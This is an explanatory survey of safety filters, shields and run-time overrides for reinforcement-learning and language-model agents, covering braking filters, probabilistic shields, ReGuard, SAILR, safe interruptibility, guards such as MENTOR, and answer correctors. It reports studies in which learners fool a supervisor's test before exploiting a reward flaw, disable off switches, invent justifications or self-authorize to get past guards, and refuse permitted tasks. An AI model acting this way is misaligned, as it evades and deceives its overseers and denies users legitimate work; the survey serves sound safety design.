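*V* is the smallest safety margin that the system would reach if the AI did everything it could to stay safe and people did the worst that the designer allowed for. If *V* is zero or more, safety is still possible. If *V* could be computed exactly, a filter could leave the AI alone until a proposed action would make *V* negative. Bajcsy and Fisac describe the ideal as intervening only "at the last possible moment".

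### Why the last moment can be the harshest

Suppose a self-driving car is traveling at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, and its planned action is to keep that speed. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Full braking at 8 m/s² takes 400/16, or 25 meters, while gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 400/4, or 100 meters.

A car's safety filter that uses full braking as its fallback can wait until an obstacle is 25 meters away, while one that only brakes gently has to start at 100 meters. Suppose the car approaches ten such obstacles, and for nine of them it would start braking by itself at 60 meters. The full-braking filter never acts those nine times, but the gentle one overrides the car every time.

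| | Last-moment filter | Gentle filter |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which it intervenes | 25 m | 100 m |
| Braking | 8 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Duration of each override | 2.5 s | 10 s |
| Overrides in ten approaches | 1 | 10 |
| Speed at the obstacle if braking starts 0.25 s late | 8.9 m/s | 0, with slightly harder braking |

The last-moment filter is better by most of the measures in the previous section. It acts less often and for less time, and it never overrides a car that was going to stop anyway. But each intervention is four times as strong, and one emergency stop may be worse than ten gentle ones for a standing passenger or a driver following close behind.

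Acting late also leaves no room for error. If the last-moment filter brakes a quarter of a second late, the car covers 5 meters first, has only 20 meters left, and hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. On a wet road, where the brakes can slow the car at only 6 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 10 m/s even without a delay. The gentle filter could make up for either problem by braking a little harder. A filter that is least restrictive in the formal sense uses up the whole safety margin, which is reasonable only if the designer knows the margin precisely.

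### Wrong models and excessive caution

When the abstraction is wrong, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve counts any behavior outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to ensure safety in environments that the abstraction covers. Suppose the tank's inflow can in fact reach 3 liters per second. The shield allows the valve to open at 93 liters, 9 liters flow in over the next three seconds, and the tank overflows even though the shield worked as designed.

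The designer could assume an inflow of up to 3 liters per second from the start. The shield would then forbid opening the valve above 90 liters, a needless restriction if the true maximum were 2 liters per second. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that needing a model is the main drawback of their method, but argue that this can't be avoided when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. Some advance knowledge is necessary to prevent the first accident, though it may cover only the features that matter for safety.

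Even with an accurate model, a shield can be overcautious if it treats every possible event as likely. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a southwest wind may push a delivery drone off course. A worst-case shield assumes the wind could divert the drone at every step, so it rules out positions up to three moves from a building, however rarely three such gusts come in a row. If a sensor could fail at any time, the same reasoning might leave no permitted actions.

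Probabilistic shields address this by accepting a small risk. The designer sets a maximum probability ε and a horizon of *h* steps, such as the length of the mission. The shield permits an action if the probability of an accident within *h* steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behavior afterwards. The shield needs a horizon because even a very rare event becomes almost certain if the system runs long enough. If the drone reaches a state with no permitted action, the shield uses a fallback such as landing, or the least risky action available.

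However, a limit on each decision doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose ε is 10% and a shortcut carries a 6% risk of a crash. The shield permits the shortcut, because the drone could fly safely from then on. If the drone survives, the shield permits another shortcut for the same reason. Over four shortcuts, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22%. A stricter shield could keep track of the risks already taken, but it would forbid actions because of dangers the drone has already escaped. Such shields also tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

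### Blending instead of switching

Probabilistic shields still switch abruptly from permitting an action to replacing it. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that such switching disturbs both the movement of the system and its learning. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the proposed action with a safe one:

committed action = (1 − *λ*) × proposed action + *λ* × safe action

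The weight *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks. For the car, a weight of one quarter on full braking and three quarters on no braking gives the gentle 2 m/s² from the earlier example. If *m* is the margin, scaled so that 1 means clearly safe and 0 means the edge of safety, then

*λ* = (*e*^(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1) / (*e*^*p* − 1)

The number *p* controls how late AutoSafe intervenes and is learned during training. With half the margin left, a *p* of 2 gives the safe action a weight of 27%, while a *p* of 8 gives it less than 2%. If a violation is imminent, AutoSafe sets *λ* to 1 and uses only the safe action.

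Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with other methods on four simulated control tasks, running each five times. On a quadrotor task, a filter that switched abruptly averaged 50 safety violations and scored 17.5, while AutoSafe had none and scored 740.8. The advantage was much smaller on the other three tasks. On a blood glucose task, neither method had any violations and the switching filter scored slightly higher. With a four-legged robot, AutoSafe's average score was higher, but scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

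A projection filter did worse than both. It reduced violations on the quadrotor from 2,437 without any filter to 877, but increased them on the four-legged robot from 1,896 to 17,502. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, and a better-designed projection filter might have done well. Still, choosing the nearest action that satisfies a constraint doesn't guarantee safety in practice.

Cao and colleagues say that minimal intervention guides their design, but AutoSafe does not satisfy non-interference. Whenever the margin is below its maximum, *λ* is above zero and AutoSafe alters the proposed action, even if that action was safe. Like the gentle braking filter, it makes many small changes to avoid a few large ones.

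Blending can also fail when there are two good options. If the agent proposes to pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the average of the two may steer straight at it. Cao and colleagues show that the machine can carry out a blend of two valid actions, but this doesn't make the blend safe. The final handover to the fallback is meant to catch such cases, but this adds another abrupt switch. Because AutoSafe calculates its margin and safe action from a model, it doesn't solve the problem of wrong models either, as its designers acknowledge.

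### Recovery instead of refusal for language-model agents

Guardrails for language models mostly classify an output and block it if it looks harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that blocking is not always safe, since a driving agent that refuses to steer as it approaches an obstacle will crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, follows Bajcsy and Fisac's design. It predicts whether the agent's next action would make a later failure unavoidable and, if so, substitutes an action intended to recover.

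ReGuard is a small language model with about a billion parameters. It receives a text description of the situation, such as the distance to each obstacle or the contents of a web page. Pandya and colleagues trained it in simulators, where it tried out actions and received a score for how close it came to failure. From these scores, it learned to estimate how safe each action is. If the estimate for an agent's proposed action is too low, ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest estimate. Once trained, the same model can be attached to different agents without access to their internals.

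The main test used a simulated car that moved at constant speed and could only steer. When ReGuard steered the whole way, the car reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The rate was 85.2% for a controller given the car's exact position, and 39.5% for GPT-5 prompted to act as a safety filter with minimal reasoning. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may not hold for newer ones.

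As a monitor, ReGuard rarely interfered without need, rejecting only 1% of the actions after which the best possible recovery would still have worked. But it approved 44% of the actions from which its own recovery then failed, because it overestimated its ability to rescue the car. This is a serious weakness in a filter that waits until the last moment to intervene, since Bajcsy and Fisac's guarantee assumes an accurate monitor. Pandya and colleagues do not formally claim that ReGuard will always keep a system safe.

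They also attached ReGuard to other language models driving the car and compared it with the usual kind of classifier, based on Llama Guard and retrained for this task. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car can't do. It didn't help the cars reach their goal more often. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model.

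Giving the classifier a recovery policy, even a good one, barely helped. The classifier had learned to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was usually too late to recover. In the braking example, a monitor that checks half a second ahead covers 10 meters of road, but the car needs 25 to stop. A monitor has to check far enough ahead for its fallback to work, so designers have to choose the two together.

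In a second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing no more than five items. Refusing to act would have left the cart over budget, and the right choice early on depended on what would still be in the cart at the end. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the small model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. With so few carts, this is weak evidence that the training helped.

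In the third test, the guardrail could only give spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers told the guardrail which way the car should turn. The driver succeeded in 44.9% of runs without advice and in 64.2% when ReGuard stepped in whenever it predicted danger. ReGuard intervened in 62% of all time steps. Pandya and colleagues note that a high intervention rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a weak driver needs frequent correction.

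A second version of the driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite. Success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and in one example ReGuard's advice stressed the danger of the obstacle and put the recommended action in capital letters. The override works here by persuading the driver, and a reward based only on safe outcomes does not penalize exaggerated warnings. If the driver were human, such a warning would be a side effect even if it prevented a crash. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that better models of how people respond to AI could also be used to manipulate people.

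## How an override changes what the system learns and does next

An override can affect an AI system's later behavior as well as the action it replaces. Suppose a shield stops a robot from driving into a wall and sends it through a door instead. The correction lasts one step, but if the robot is still learning, it may learn that driving at the wall got it through the door, and try the same thing in a building without a shield. A language-model agent usually learns nothing permanent from a single block, but the block becomes part of its prompt and influences what it proposes next.

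### What the learner records

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from records of each situation, the action it took, the reward it received and the situation that followed. When a shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide which action to record. Suppose going through the door earns the robot 10 points and the designer can subtract 15 points for each override.

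| Recorded action | The robot's data | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Driving at the wall earned 10 | Keeps proposing it, and crashes without the shield |
| Safe | Going through the door earned 10 | Learns the value of the door but nothing about the wall |
| Proposed, with a penalty | Driving at the wall earned −5 | Stops proposing it |
| Both, with a penalty on the proposed one | The wall earned −5 and the door earned 10 | Learns about both |

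Recording only the safe action is accurate but incomplete. If the robot initially estimated that driving at the wall was worth 20 points, nothing corrects that estimate, so the robot keeps proposing to drive at the wall and the shield has to override it every time.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared shielding methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. Every method kept the system safe, and penalizing the learner whenever the shield stepped in improved performance. A penalty may not help everywhere, since the robot in Alshiekh and colleagues' 15×9 grid found its best route only without one. This is possibly because a penalty discourages the learner from approaching the limits of what the shield allows, even if the best route runs close to them.

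Replacement also did better on average than masking or projection, even though the replacement action need not resemble the one the system proposed. The smallest correction did not produce the best learner, at least on these two tasks.

### Depending on the shield

A designer may want to remove the shield after training, for instance because it relies on planning that is too slow for real use. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method called SAILR for this situation. It needs a backup policy, such as braking, that is safe from the starting position. At each step:

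1. SAILR estimates the risk of the proposed action and the risk of switching to the backup policy immediately.
2. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a set threshold, the backup policy takes over and guides the robot to safety.
3. The learner's record ends with the proposed action and a penalty of −1, as if the episode had stopped there.

Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so when the learner is overridden, it receives the penalty and loses any reward it could have received afterwards. It also gets no reward for being rescued, unlike the robot that recorded its trip through the door as a reward for driving at the wall.

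Wagener and colleagues prove that this makes the learner safe on its own. In the simplest case, if the learner comes within *ε* of the best possible score under these rules, then without the shield it is at most *ε* riskier than the backup policy. Its total reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most

2*P* / (1 − *γ*) + *ε*

where *P* is roughly the probability that the shield would override the comparison policy at some point, and *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With *γ* at 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If the shield would override the best policy 1% of the time, the first term allows a loss of 2 points. If it would do so 20% of the time, the possible loss is 40. An overcautious shield can therefore leave the learner with a worse policy even after the designer removes it.

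The proof also requires that the learner always have some action that does not trigger an override. An experiment with a simulated two-legged robot shows what can happen otherwise. The robot earned reward for running fast but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple shield, which predicted the height after the next action, prevented every violation during training, but the robot was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed it. The researchers think this probably happened because the robot could reach positions where every action triggered the shield. A learner can then collect reward on the way to such a position and accept the penalty at the end. Robots trained with shields that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without the shields.

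The opposite mismatch arises when a designer adds a shield to a robot that trained without one. Suppose the robot's policy sends it down a corridor that is now unsafe. The shield moves it back one step, the policy sends it forward again, and this repeats indefinitely, so the robot never arrives even though each correction is small. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a shield can cause such oscillation or leave a robot stuck if it waits until the agent is about to take an unsafe action. Their shield checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for several steps. If not, it simulates how the agent and the shield would behave together and uses the results to choose a better route. Intervening earlier may avoid a long series of corrections.

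### Learning to avoid the overseer

A system that loses reward when people override it can avoid overrides by behaving safely or by escaping oversight. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for a trip outside falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to avoid the more important job. If the robot could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that instead.

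Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the relevant entry toward a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over all actions *a*′ available in the next state *s*′
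- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that actually follows

Here *r* is the immediate reward. Q-learning bases the value of being outside on the best action available there, which is carrying a box, even if the operator shut the robot down instead. Sarsa includes the shutdowns in its average, so the value it assigns to going outside falls.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns the behavior that would be best if it were never interrupted again. They treat each interruption as a temporary change to the learner's own policy, so that interruptions don't appear to be part of the task. They prove that Q-learning is then safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too after a small change. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that any policy can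 be made interruptible, but that doing so may change which policy the system learns.

The proof requires the learner to try every action in every state again and again, but an operator who always interrupts in the same situation prevents this. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the system ignore some interruptions, though fewer over time. In one version, it ignores an interruption at step *t* with probability *c*/ln *t*, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* equal to 1, it would still ignore one interruption in ten after about 22,000 steps. That may be tolerable when the interruption is meant to keep a robot from getting wet, but not when it is meant to keep the robot from hitting somebody. With a smaller *c*, the system ignores fewer interruptions but explores more slowly.

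Simpler remedies have their own problems. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers switching off learning while the operator holds down the button. If pressing the button also ends the trial, the agent still collects less reward overall. The designer could add reward to make up for the loss, but adding too much would give the agent a reason to seek interruptions.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to almost any kind of override. It adds one rule, *P*(*a* | *π*, *s*), to the standard description of a learning problem. The rule gives the probability that action *a* takes effect in state *s* when the agent's policy is *π*. Because the rule depends on the whole policy, it also covers an overseer who tests how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

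In one of their experiments, such an overseer monitors an agent that chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place, the agent can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more in each. If the agent enters reality, the overseer runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there. An aborted task earns −3. 10% of the time, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose, to ensure exploration. The average rewards below account for these switches.

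| Learning algorithm | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

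Each algorithm's learned policy was the same in all 100 runs. Virtual Sarsa updates its table with the action its policy would have chosen next, so it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that took effect and learns to go where nobody is checking. Evolution strategies try whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They found a policy that behaves well in the supervisor's test and exploits the flaw afterwards.

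Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they keep getting caught and so reveal the flaw in the reward, which evolution strategies conceal. Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter. A penalty like SAILR's therefore seems safest when the learner can't influence how the shield detects danger.

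Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions will ignore damage to its own ability to act. In two further tests, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable their off switch, but they walked through a bottle of whisky that made most of their later actions random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

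Designers can sometimes get both results by choosing which action to record, as in the wall example. If they record the action the agent proposed before the whisky altered it, Q-learning treats the alteration as part of the world and learns to avoid the bottle. For the off switch, they would record the action that took effect, so that the agent learns to ignore the override. These environments were tiny, and an agent could store a value for every state and action in them, so the results are better evidence of the incentives each algorithm creates than of how a large neural network would respond.

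### What logs cannot show about a blocked agent

Deployed agents receive this feedback mostly through the prompt. Suppose two payment assistants have identical logs, in which each exceeded a daily cap by sending a landlord $100. A developer then adds a gate that blocks such transfers. One assistant reports the failure to its user, while the other tries to send the money through a different account. The old logs could not have revealed this difference, because neither assistant had ever received a refusal.

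Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose violations a judge detects equally well. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data on ungated behavior and the judge's accuracy can therefore establish how much intervention each system needs.

Ray also reran 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22, a net reduction of only 7. Ray treats the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what agents do next. If the agent's answers varied randomly between runs, some of these differences could be due to chance, particularly for the lighter gate.

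The gate can also do better by accounting for its own earlier decisions. In a two-step model of an agent that retries after a block, Ray calculated the lowest intervention cost that kept unsafe episodes to 5%. It was 1.137 for a gate with a fixed threshold and 0.551 for one that used the full history. Developers therefore need to test an agent with the gate running, and Ray asks them to report whether the agent can detect a block.

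### The cost of refusing an agent

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens after a refusal. In the main test, a simulated planner had to evacuate a casualty and deliver the person's medical record to a hospital. The planner knew the travel times but not the rules about who may receive the record. A shield tried each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and carried it out only if the result obeyed the rules.

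| 400 episodes | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0% |
| Record delivered | 100% | 85.0% |

The shield blocked an action in 308 episodes. The planner still made a compliant delivery in 80.5% of these, typically after two extra tool calls and one more round of planning. In the other 60 episodes, it could not reach any hospital that was allowed to have the record, so failure was the correct outcome. Checking an action took about 5 millionths of a second on average, so nearly all the added time came from replanning.

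The high recovery rate partly reflects how the researchers built the planner, which tried the next hospital if the shield refused a destination and requested any missing authorization before trying again. A language model may not use the reason for a refusal as well. When Kekatos and colleagues substituted Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode even when nobody was attacking the agent. Under attack, the agent reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the shield and in none of 12 with it. The samples are small and the model is weak by current standards, but the refusals show that a shield can repeatedly interrupt an agent that would mostly have stayed within the rules without it.

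### Silent replacement or an explained refusal

An overseer could avoid this replanning by silently substituting a permitted action. Suppose the payment gate reduces the $100 transfer to $50 but returns the usual confirmation. The assistant would tell its user that the rent is paid, and might spend the remaining money on something else. Although the substitution changes only one number, every later step relies on a false account of what happened. This is less of a problem for a shielded water heater, because its next reading of the water level reflects the valve setting that took effect.

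A refusal at least leaves the agent with accurate information, but it may not help the agent finish its task. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on workflows governed by written manuals, such as company travel rules. In one task, the user requested business class on a flight too short to qualify. A guard called AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and 5 runs ended with no flight booked.

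A wrong reason can be just as unhelpful. In one run, another guard, DynaGuard, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches. The reason given each time was that the agent had failed to get the user's confirmation. The manual did not require confirmation for that task, so the agent had no way to satisfy the guard.

MENTOR is a shield that returns the rule the agent broke and a specific call that would be allowed, such as the same flight in economy class. With this feedback, Qwen3, a small open model, completed 80% of a set of banking tasks correctly in all five attempts, up from 37%. A second version also changes the probabilities of words while the model writes a tool call, ruling out forbidden calls and favoring useful ones. Qwen3 completed 63% of the tasks in all five attempts with this version. But in another set of tests, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to act on written feedback,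 and the second version helped it more than the first.

The second version also gave the agent written advice, so this isn't a clean comparison between explaining an override and hiding it. A cleaner test would keep the gate and the substitute actions the same and vary only whether the agent was told about the override.

### Whether to tell the model

The main argument for telling the model what took effect is that it can then correct its plan, stop repeating a forbidden call and give its user an accurate report. Claude Code's refusal messages serve this purpose.

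One argument against giving the agent a reason is that it can learn from the reason how to get its action approved. In the travel tests, the booking tool itself rejected business class with a message that it required an urgent business need. Agents without a shield then often invented one. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own system, which refused to release a medical record without authorization but gave the agent access to the tool that granted authorization. The agent authorized itself and released the record.

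An attacker who controls part of the agent's input might also use the reasons to plan a way around the shield. Kekatos and colleagues tested this and found no effect, but they note that their sample was too small to rule one out.

If a developer later trains the model on transcripts that contain overrides, and rewards it for finishing tasks, the override notices give it evidence about what the overseer detects. Langlois and Everitt's results suggest that some training methods would then favor policies that merely pass the checks. Removing the notices from the transcripts wouldn't necessarily help, since their agents trained with evolution strategies learned to fool the supervisor from total reward alone.

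These objections apply to some details more than others. An agent needs to know that its action did not take effect, and it benefits from a permitted alternative. It has less need for the score that triggered a classifier or a list of exceptions to the rule. MENTOR suggested economy class without inviting the agent to claim an urgent need. When one agent claimed one anyway, the shield blocked the booking because the user's original request had not mentioned it. Kekatos and colleagues fixed their shield in a similar way, by recording who issued each authorization and rejecting any that came from the agent.

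## Rewriting a model's answers

When a shield refuses an agent's action, the agent has to find another. With text, an overseer can instead rewrite a draft before anyone reads it. This can preserve much more of an answer than a refusal does, but it can also change the answer's meaning.

### Critique and revision during training

The method goes back to Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt:

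1. The model drafts an answer. When a user wanted to get into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended a hacking app.
2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to critique the draft against it. The model replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The program asks the model to rewrite the draft without the harmful content. The new answer advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.
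4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.

Bai and colleagues ran this on about 183,000 prompts and trained a new model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. In a second stage, they trained it further using an AI's judgments of which answers were less harmful.

All this rewriting happens before release. It changes the model instead of overriding it, and users of the finished model have no original answer to restore. But the same loop can run on live answers, and the training results give some idea of the downsides of repeated rewriting.

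Bai and colleagues scored each revision with models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness rose with every revision and helpfulness fell, while a score combining the two rose. Some of the lost helpfulness was harmful help, such as naming a hacking app, and the scores don't separate this from the loss of useful content. In the samples the researchers read, the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later improvements were less obvious. They also warn that high scores are less reliable. An overseer who wanted to change as little as possible would probably stop after one revision.

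A critique is weak evidence of why the text changed. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revision improved the answer, and for large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference to harmlessness.

The rewriting instruction also did not ask the model to keep the rest of the draft, and the wifi answer kept almost none of it. After too much training in the second stage, the model began adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. A run-time corrector that did the same could be switched off, but removing this behavior from a trained model takes more training.

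### Separate corrector models

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved the rewriting to run time. Its corrector is a second, usually smaller model that receives the question and the first model's answer and writes the version the user reads. The corrector needs no access to the first model's internals, so it can serve many models.

To create training data for the corrector, GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators revised answers from several open models according to written principles. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged. The corrector was trained first to copy answers, then to correct them, and the copying warm-up improved the results.

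Ji and colleagues attached correctors of three sizes to 11 models. The 7-billion-parameter corrector improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8%. They report two averages for helpfulness, 68.9% and 21.9%. The lower figure is more relevant to a safety override because it matches the average for questions about harmful topics, while the higher one matches the average of their empathy and reasoning tests.

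They also tried prompting models to critique and revise their own answers at run time. With GPT-4, this self-critique raised helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%, compared with 17.5% and 26.9% for the separate corrector. The corrector improved harmlessness more but helpfulness less, although Ji and colleagues describe it as ahead on both. The corrector also made GPT-4 very slightly less reliable on a test of common misconceptions, which is a risk when a weaker model writes the final answer.

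Aligner does not satisfy non-interference and isn't meant to. Much of its benefit on cautious models came from adding information to answers that were already safe. Ji and colleagues also found a steering vector that adjusted how much the corrector changed an answer, from copying it to heavily rewriting it.

Two later designs limit where the rewriting happens. *Stream Aligner* (2025) works sentence by sentence, copying acceptable sentences and rewriting the rest. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, add small sets of extra weights to the original model. One set acts as a router that checks the finished answer and picks one of six correctors for harms such as profanity, social bias or violence. If the router detects no harm, the system can return the original answer. The router scored above 80% on F1, a measure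 that penalizes both false positives and misses.

A corrector that specializes in one kind of harm can still change more of an answer than necessary. Campbell and colleagues trained the correctors on pairs from existing datasets, each made up of a harmful answer and a safe answer to the same prompt. In one of their examples, the harmful answer starts to explain how to manipulate someone, and the safe answer is a general offer to help. The corrector therefore learns to replace an answer with a different one, even where removing a sentence would have been enough. Because the router picks only one category, an answer that is both profane and biased goes to a single specialist.

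### Editing an agent's reasoning

Many agents write out a short plan, or "thought", before each action. An overseer can rewrite the thought and let the agent choose its action again. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter corrector to rewrite thoughts in this way. They trained it to reproduce safe, useful thoughts unchanged, and to make the smallest correction that would change the decision when a thought was unsafe or showed the agent refusing a permitted task.

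They tested it on 1,000 groups of four related tasks. In one group, a harmless task has alarming wording. The agent must "inject" a "fabricated" invoice into a log that never leaves a test environment. Its harmful counterpart sounds like routine audit preparation but puts an altered invoice into a company's real accounts. Of the other two tasks, one is openly harmless and one is openly harmful.

| Overseer | GPT-5.5: alarming but permitted tasks completed | GPT-5.5: disguised harmful tasks handled safely | Qwen3.5: permitted tasks completed | Qwen3.5: harmful tasks handled safely |
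|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 99.5% | 23.7% | 87.2% |
| GuardAgent, which checks tool calls | 18.2% | 99.9% | 26.0% | 94.6% |
| Untrained corrector | 46.7% | 87.6% | 38.9% | 88.6% |
| Trained corrector | 57.8% | 99.5% | 55.6% | 97.0% |

Across ten combinations of models and agent software, the trained corrector raised completion of the permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the disguised harmful tasks by 5.4. GuardAgent can block harmful actions, but this does little to help an agent that refuses permitted tasks.

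Most overrides restrain a system, but this approach can also make it less cautious. With the untrained corrector, GPT-5.5 completed more permitted tasks but also carried out harmful ones that it would otherwise have avoided. Even the trained version reduced GPT-5.5's safety score over all four kinds of task from 99.4% to 95.5%. Since the score on disguised harmful tasks did not change, the scores on the other three kinds must have fallen by about 5 points on average.

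AI judges scored the runs, and the completion figures are probably noisy. When several people rated the same runs for helpfulness on a four-point scale, they gave identical scores only about half the time. Still, completion rose in all ten combinations, often by a large amount.

In one example, a user asked an agent to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system and publish praise for a named student. The agent refused, but it then agreed to a "creative writing exercise" that mocked her with cultural stereotypes, and it posted the result publicly. With the corrector, it published the praise and refused the mockery.

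Changing a few words in a thought can therefore alter the agent's next action, what it observes afterwards and all its later decisions. For this reason, Yang and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee.

### Measuring what an edit preserves

Designers often just instruct the corrector to leave good text alone. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, instructs one corrector to repeat any safe thought verbatim. But models don't reliably follow such instructions.

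Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars and the expert feedback the students had received. Even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar, the models changed the essays considerably, and in similar directions. The students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America might not be ready for the cars. In Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The feedback may have prompted some changes in content, but it can't explain why a grammar correction reversed a comparison.

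Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in wording by comparing how often each word appears before and after editing, using a score related to the KL divergence. This detects changes in vocabulary but ignores word order, so swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" in a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves the score at zero. They also compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, which are better at detecting a general drift in subject or attitude.

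Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, combined a mechanical measure with human judgment. Their system corrects factual claims. It turns a passage into questions, searches the web for evidence, and edits the passage only where the evidence disagrees. They score preservation as

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance / original length, 0)

Intent is 1 if human raters find that the revision completely preserves the original purpose, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn one text into the other.

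Without a preservation score, an editor could make a passage perfectly supported by replacing it with a web page. An earlier system, EFEC, often shrank several sentences to one. On a set of factual passages, it raised the share of sentences supported by evidence from 35% to 48%, but preserved the intent of only 16% of passages. RARR raised support less, to 43%, but preserved the intent of 90%. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until everything was supported, the preservation score was still 88%, so these passages could be fully supported without changing most of their text.

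Edit distance alone can be misleading. One passage claimed that Homer Simpson has five fingers and can therefore count to five on one hand. RARR found that he has four and changed the 5 to a 4, but kept the conclusion. The passage now contradicts itself, even though over 99% of it was preserved as measured by edit distance. The formula also penalizes necessary changes, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a thoroughly mistaken passage may need rewriting from the start.

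They also tested whether the edited passage could still be used to answer the original question. For simple factual questions, accuracy rose by about 5% after RARR's edits. For questions that needed several steps of reasoning, it fell slightly, partly because later steps still relied on facts that RARR had changed.

### Refusing, answering in part, or rewriting

An overseer who finds one dangerous detail in an answer could refuse the whole request, give only the safe part, or rewrite the answer to avoid the detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part itself. Like constitutional revision, this training changes the model and uses no second writer at run time.

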